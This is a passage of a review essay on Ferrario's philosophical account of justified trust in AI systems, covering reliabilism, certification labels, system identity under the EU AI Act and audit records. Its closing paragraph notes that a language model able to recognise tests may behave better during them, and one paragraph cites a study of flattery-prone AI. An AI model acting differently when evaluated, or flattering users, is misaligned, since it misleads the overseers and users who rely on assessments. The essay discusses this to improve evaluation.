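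Any version of the measure also requires us to identify the type of process that produced a credence, which is the generality problem again. Ferrario's definitions make this problem worse, because his assessment process covers every user's assessments of a system and his formula can pool many users' credences. Taken literally, these definitions give each system a single assessment process. Suppose nine physicians study the audits and arrive at a credence of 0.9, which is correct, and a tenth arrives at 0.9 because she likes the interface. Her colleagues' diligence would then justify her credence. Ferrario also allows the formula to cover many of one person's credences, but this would still mix that person's careful and careless judgements.

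Pettigrew adopts a solution from the philosopher Juan Comesaña. Two people can have the same evidence and the same belief, but one may believe because of the evidence and the other out of wishful thinking. Any theory of justification therefore has to consider what a belief is based on, and Comesaña uses this basis to define the process. "A credence of 0.9 based on the audit" and "a credence of 0.9 based on the interface" are then different processes with different track records. Ferrario probably needs this solution, but it would move his account further from the theory he adopted, because it is close to Tang's preferred theory, which also starts from a person's grounds.

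Even with this repair, we still have to choose which cases to count. Suppose the physician who read quarterly audits had a credence of 0.9 all year, but the new drug lowered the chance from 0.9 to 0.7 in the last quarter. With a tolerance of 0.05, the linear version of the formula gives 0.905 for the whole year but 0.762 for the last quarter alone. A long period hides the change, while a very short one measures only whether this particular credence is accurate, which removes the difference between a justified credence and a vindicated one. It seems reasonable to count situations similar to the present one, but the formula doesn't specify how similar they have to be.

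Computational reliabilism has the same problem with its algorithms. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* discusses a face recognition program that works well until people start wearing surgical masks. He says its reliability depended on faces being uncovered, and users should suspend judgement about it until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. The same advice would suit the physician after the new drug arrives, provided she realises that the drug matters.

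### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, Durán reports, the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different objection to reliabilism about algorithms, arguing that the severity of errors matters as well as their frequency. Suppose a program for identifying suspects is nearly always right but places one innocent person at the scene of a crime. The error hardly changes the program's success rate, but according to Humphreys it can be enough to make us stop considering the program reliable.

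Durán accepts that this is a serious challenge and replies by asking where the error came from. A random malfunction may be bad luck, like a wrong guess by a student who generally understands the mathematics. If the error recurs when someone runs the program again under similar conditions, it is probably systematic. In that case, the evidence for the program's reliability was flawed, and people should revise or replace it.

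One of Durán's examples is a neural network that supposedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy. He argues that accuracy was the wrong evidence to rely on, because the network did not draw on any theory of what leads to crime. Another example is NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. It wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, and nobody had checked for this. Durán wants wider scrutiny by doctors and others to catch such oversights, and would let a community's judgement override the other evidence.

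This is sensible advice about what to do after an error, but giving it means accepting much of Humphreys's point. A grave mistake prompts an investigation that a trivial one would not, so severity does affect whether we should keep regarding an algorithm as reliable. It is also not always possible to run the program again. In one of Durán's own cases, the Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch because its software could not handle a velocity value.

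Humphreys's objection concerns the errors of algorithms, and Ferrario can answer it fairly easily in that form. A contract can rule out a particular kind of error, so that a single serious failure puts a system below its threshold. The objection is harder to answer when applied to the assessment process. Suppose 99 credences are exactly right, but the hundredth is 0.95 for a system whose chance of being trustworthy is 0.05. With the linear rule and a tolerance of 0.05, the formula gives 0.944 out of a maximum of 0.952, even though that one mistake might be the one that harms patients. Ferrario allows other scoring rules, so researchers could use one that penalizes overconfidence more heavily when a system is dangerous. Such a rule would have to account for how harmful mistakes are, which the linear and Brier scores leave out.

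### Whether a justified user may act

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) criticise computational reliabilism from the user's perspective. They work on a project developing a robot to help emergency services with hazards such as dirty bombs. When the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt infer that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together, so the same output can lead to a justified belief in one user and an unjustified one in another.

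This supports Ferrario's decision to look at how users judge a system, but it counts against pooling their credences. Computational reliabilism has also moved toward considering users. Durán now includes in the process the setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the theory similarly. The contrast between an account of algorithms and an account of users is therefore less sharp than it was in 2018.

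Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the standard for reliability should rise with the stakes. They use a familiar example in which someone sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. She seems to know that she can come back tomorrow if missing the deposit would mean a small fine, but if it would be disastrous, she seems not to know until she has checked the opening hours. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can affect knowledge this way. Ferrario sets no minimum score for a reliable process, so he could make it depend on the stakes, but he may not need to. A credence of 0.9 already leaves a 10% chance that the program is untrustworthy, and the physician can weigh that chance against the harm the program might do. The stakes can therefore change what she should do without changing whether her credence is justified.

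Their most important criticism is that users cannot tell from the outside whether a process is reliable. To act responsibly, someone needs her own reasons to think that her way of forming beliefs is reliable, and these should be stronger when more is at stake. Durán and Formanek already required such reasons, but Ferrario's definition does not. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to his account than to the theory it targets.

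Schmidt and Blatt think most users will have to get such reasons from certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against recognised standards. Developers would tell certifiers about the system's main parts, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. Certifiers would also examine how people use the system and what training they need. For instance, a police officer who does not know that the robot's radiation map works for solid sources could misread it in a contaminated laboratory. The physician would then need a reason to trust the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt reply that this trust is usually reasonable in liberal democracies, where certifiers are open to public scrutiny. This reply is good enough for most practical purposes, but it does not answer a sceptic who asks for a further reason at every step.

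Ferrario could accept all of this and keep his definition if he made having reasons a separate condition for acting on a justified credence. The best reason a certifier could give the physician would be a measurement of how closely the confidence of clinicians like her follows the program's actual performance.

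## What the account means for reliance, audits and re-assessment, 2024 to 2026

Ferrario pointed out in 2024 that users cannot run the designers' tests when they have a decision to make, so they depend on audits, certification labels and other users' reports. On his account, these sources justify a user's confidence only if they tend to bring it close to the probability that the system is trustworthy. Most research on labels has examined the simpler question of whether people trust a system more when it has one.

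### What labels do to confidence

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, ran the label study that Ferrario cites. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, a sample that matched the Swiss census. The survey covered high-stakes uses of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval) and low-stakes uses (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison). For both, a label increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high.

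The researchers used the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation had already developed for digital services in general. To get it, a company asks outside auditors to check its service against 35 criteria: 12 on security, 8 on data protection, 9 on reliability and 6 on fair treatment of users. A separate committee reviews the audit, and the company has to fix any faults. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that period. Interviewees wanted the auditors to be independent. The interviews also suggested that labels can ease worries about privacy but do less to ease worries about a model's performance. That is a serious limit for the physician. One of the reliability criteria is about keeping the service running, and meeting it is little evidence that the program still recognises sepsis.

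Later results conflict. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through a financial adviser. Some read that an agency had certified their automated adviser, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take account of their preferences. Neither statement had much effect on trust or on how much money people handed over. News that the investment had succeeded or failed did change their trust. This is discouraging because one investment can easily do well or badly by luck, whereas a proof covers every possible input for the property it concerns.

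But *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which labels raised trust and people's intention to use AI. Labels that listed the principles behind them had a stronger effect. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less.

Whether that last reaction is a mistake depends on how auditors award the label. Suppose 70 of 100 sepsis programs meet their thresholds, and 50 of the 100 have a label. If the auditors are good, perhaps 45 of the labelled programs pass, leaving 25 passes among the unlabelled ones. A physician who knows these figures should be 90% confident in a labelled program and 50% confident in an unlabelled one. If companies can buy the label regardless of performance, about 35 in each group pass, and she should be 70% confident either way. Trusting a program more because it has a label is therefore sensible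 in the first market but an error in the second. Experiments with imagined systems cannot show which it is, because imagined systems have no pass rate.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI prone to flattery. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people. A study of calibration therefore needs to measure behaviour as well as stated confidence.

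### Reliance first, trust second

Ferrario turned to behaviour in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared online in December 2025. He starts with reliance because nobody disputes that people rely on machines, and he asks what they expect when they do. He answers that reliance should be appropriate, efficient and calibrated.

Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob relies on it appropriately if he follows its correct predictions and uses his own judgement when the AI is wrong. He can do this and still be inefficient. Bob checks the system's documentation against the latest research, interrupts colleagues on their rounds for second opinions and gets an engineer to build him a special interface, while his colleagues do just as well with far less effort. Reliance is calibrated if the system's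 trustworthiness causes it through a sound assessment of what the system can do. A doctor who follows the AI because she likes the screen does not meet this condition, even if every prediction she follows is correct.

Ferrario treats trust as a measure of efficiency. He keeps the two ideas behind the 2023 formula, that trust falls with monitoring and rises with the expected gain. Bob can therefore trust the AI more by checking it less. If hospital rules require him to keep checking, his trust can still grow as he learns about the system and becomes more confident in it.

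This differs considerably from the 2019 model, in which someone could rely on a system, check it constantly and have no simple trust in it. In the new account, anyone who relies on a system trusts it to some degree, and the belief that it is trustworthy is no longer a layer of trust. Ferrario's 2023 paper with Loi and Viganò had already made most of this change by treating trust as a measurable property of reliance. Ferrario now adds a reason for treating trust this way: people want to reach their goals without wasting effort.

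He also redefines trustworthiness as the capability that gives people reasons to rely on a system with a high level of trust. This definition seems to survive the 2023 counterexample of the employee who is too forgetful to be worth supervising. His forgetfulness gives his boss a reason not to supervise him, but no reason to rely on him.

The meaning of "calibrated" has also changed. In the 2024 account, it described a credence that matched an objective probability, even by luck. In the pragmatic paper, it depends on what causes the reliance, which takes more work to assess but is an improvement.

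The theory of justified credence appears in the new framework only in a footnote, where Ferrario says that process reliabilism "seems a good starting point" for justifying beliefs about a system's trustworthiness. This caution is reasonable given the difficulties with the objective probability, but it leaves a gap, because calibrated reliance requires a sound assessment and the paper has no worked-out test for one. Ferrario also acknowledges that nobody has systematically tested the measure of trust, and that it needs a better account of how people form the probabilities they put into it.

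Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think researchers apply calibration to too many kinds of decision. Michaela Benk worked on the 2023 label study and has published with Ferrario. The paper imagines a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. Asking whether the hiker trusted the AI to the right degree misses the problem, which is that shelter mattered more than distance. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs a known correct answer and a standard that does not change while the person decides.

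The sepsis program more or less meets these conditions, since doctors usually find out later who had sepsis. A chatbot that helps a family decide whether a dying relative should have another operation does not meet them, because the right choice depends on what the family wants, and the conversation may change what they want.

### When a system stops being the same system

A physician's credence is about one system at one time, so last year's audit is useful to her only if it is evidence about the system she uses now. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asks when two AI systems are the same and when a system remains the same after a change. He adapts a theory by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who identify an artefact by its function, the principle by which its parts work together, and the standard arrangement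 of those parts. Most AI systems have no standard arrangement, so Ferrario uses the trustworthiness profile, the full set of contracts that a system must uphold. Systems at two different times are the same if they have the same function, trustworthiness profile and trustworthiness level.

In his toy example, the only contract is to keep accuracy above 90%. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is at least 70% but below 90%, and 0 if it is below 70%.

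| Change in accuracy | Change in level | Same system? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 to 0.91 | None (1) | Yes |
| 0.91 to 0.89 | 1 to 0.5 | No |
| 0.89 to 0.71 | None (0.5) | Yes |

A loss of two percentage points in accuracy can make a system count as a different one, while a loss of 18 can leave it the same. Ferrario has a good reason not to use a margin instead, even though this looks arbitrary. If A is the same system as B, and B is the same as C, then A has to be the same as C, and a margin would break this rule. If systems counted as the same whenever their accuracies were within 0.02 of each other, the system at 0.93 would be the same as the one at 0.91, and the one at 0.91 the same as the one at 0.89, but the first would not be the same as the last.

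On this view, whether two systems are the same does not depend on their physical make-up. Two parcel-sorting machines that run different models are the same, as sorting robots, if their functions, profiles and levels match. Two copies of a program that detects bone fractures stop being the same if one hospital retrains its copy carefully, the other does not, and the copies' levels then differ.

One worry is that systems would go in and out of existence as their performance rises and falls. Ferrario replies that designers can choose levels that small variations do not affect. He compares a large drop in performance to taking a watch apart. The loose gears are not a watch, and he says that putting them back together makes a different watch from the same parts.

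Neither reply is very convincing. Wide levels help only when a system is well away from a boundary. A system whose accuracy is 0.91 in January, 0.89 in February and 0.91 in March would still change level twice. And most people who collect a watch from the repairer think they have got their own watch back.

The formula seems to support their view. It compares only two moments, so the system in March is the same as the one in January. Yet Ferrario describes a fitness app whose level falls because of a bug and recovers after engineers replace the model, and he concludes that the original app did not survive. He could remove the conflict by requiring the level to stay constant throughout, but then a system would permanently cease to exist after a single bad month.

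This fits awkwardly with the 2024 account, in which all copies of the sepsis program had the same chance of being trustworthy and 90 passes out of 100 were evidence about every copy. The copies still belong to one kind, because function alone determines the kind. But a copy that has dropped a level is no longer the same system as the others, and it is less clear why their results should be evidence about the physician's copy.

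Ferrario does not discuss a stranger consequence. If the threshold for trustworthiness lies at the boundary between two levels, a trustworthy system can never become untrustworthy, because it stops existing and an untrustworthy successor replaces it. The physician can avoid this puzzle by asking about whatever program is running in her hospital today.

### The AI Act's missing test

The question of sameness has legal effects in the European Union. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, applies his criteria to the EU's AI Act, which has special rules for high-risk uses such as border control and law enforcement. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements for accuracy, data governance, human oversight and other matters. Depending on the system, the provider can do this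 internally or must use an outside body. Afterwards the provider must keep collecting evidence that the system still complies, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Ferrario had few details of this stage because he was writing before the European Commission's template for monitoring plans, which was due by February 2026.

The Act treats a system as new after a "substantial modification" and requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if it was not planned for in the first assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

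One of Ferrario's examples is a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the program explains its results. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider points to stable accuracy and insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a full re-assessment. Because the new constraints and explanations alter the program's trustworthiness profile, Ferrario sides with the clinicians unless the original contracts had allowed for these changes.

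Ferrario argues that the EU AI Act already contains most of his test for whether an AI system remains the same system over time. The Act's "intended purpose" corresponds to the system's function in his test, its legal requirements to the trustworthiness profile, and its monitoring to the level of trustworthiness. He notes that his test gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a system to persist, while the Act gives only a sufficient condition for it to count as new. The Act also has no rule for combining the requirements into a single level of trustworthiness.

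Ferrario's criteria and the Act also differ over drift. A substantial modification under the Act is a change to the system, whereas a trustworthiness level can fall because the world has changed. If a new drug makes the sepsis program much less accurate, the program can become a new system under Ferrario's criteria even though nobody has changed it. Under the Act, this looks like non-compliance that monitoring is meant to catch rather than a substantial modification.

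The Act has no test for whether two systems on the market at the same time count as the same system. Ferrario imagines a vendor that offers two face recognition systems, A and B, to two airports. They passed identical tests and are equally accurate, but A is faster and costs much more. The authorities say that A and B are the same product because speed makes no difference to passengers who are queuing anyway. On Ferrario's criteria, whether they are the same depends on whether speed is in the profile and, if so, whether A's extra speed puts A on a higher level. The same question comes up when one system causes a serious incident and regulators have to decide whether a near-identical product under another name needs the same fix.

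His first recommendation is that providers describe a system's intended purpose precisely enough to test. This is hard for a chatbot because its technical function is to generate text, but people may treat it as a therapist. He wants providers to document such roles, list prohibited uses and test for them before release.

Second, he recommends standard reporting of trustworthiness, including a single overall level. Providers would publish the measures they use, the weight of each and how they combine them. He argues that regulators would demand far too many re-assessments if they reacted to every small change in every measure. A temporary dip in one property could be acceptable if the others stayed high.

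Publishing the weights is a good idea, but the overall level could hide a breach. A system must meet each of the Act's requirements, so high accuracy does not make up for becoming unfair to older patients. An overall level might help regulators decide where to look first, but they would still have to check each requirement.

### What an assessor could use

Auditors could build a procedure from Ferrario's account, although he does not provide one. An auditor would first state a threshold, so that "90% confident that this program is trustworthy" means 90% confident that it meets, say, a particular standard of accuracy and uptime on a particular date. She would then record her judgements and whether each program met its threshold. If 18 of the 20 programs she gave a credence of 0.9 met their thresholds, a physician relying on her has good reason to take her next 0.9 seriously. If only 12 did,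 the physician should treat it as closer to 0.6.

The auditor also needs a rule for when old evidence expires. Ferrario's 2026 paper includes a checklist for deciding whether two systems are the same, on which auditors record how long the decision stays valid and what would trigger a new check. An auditor could set the same kind of limits on her confidence in the sepsis program, so that her judgement lapses after six months, or as soon as the provider retrains the model or the hospital changes its treatment of infections. Under the three-year label in the Scharowski study, such a change could go unnoticed until the next audit.

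*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), from two American national laboratories, partly overlaps with Ferrario's account. It grades an AI system from 1 to 4 on performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. The performance grade reflects how well developers know what the system can do, so a poor system that they have tested thoroughly can get a 4, much as a low credence can be justified on Ferrario's account. The top grade also requires developers to measure how well people do their own task with the system's help. But the model does not check whether users who read the grades end up with the right level of confidence, as Ferrario's measure is meant to do.

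A track record would also help people who review safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. If a reviewer says she is 95% confident in a whole safety case, her confidence is hard to check, because serious accidents are rare and a run of safe systems may be luck. She could build a record faster on the smaller claims in the case, such as that a filter will block a given share of dangerous requests.

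However, the outcomes in the record must reflect how the system behaves in ordinary use. A language model that can recognise a test may behave better during it. An assessor who checks her predictions only against similar tests could then have an excellent record and still be wrong about the system people are using. She would need evidence from real use, or from tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use. Ferrario discusses neither safety cases nor test recognition.
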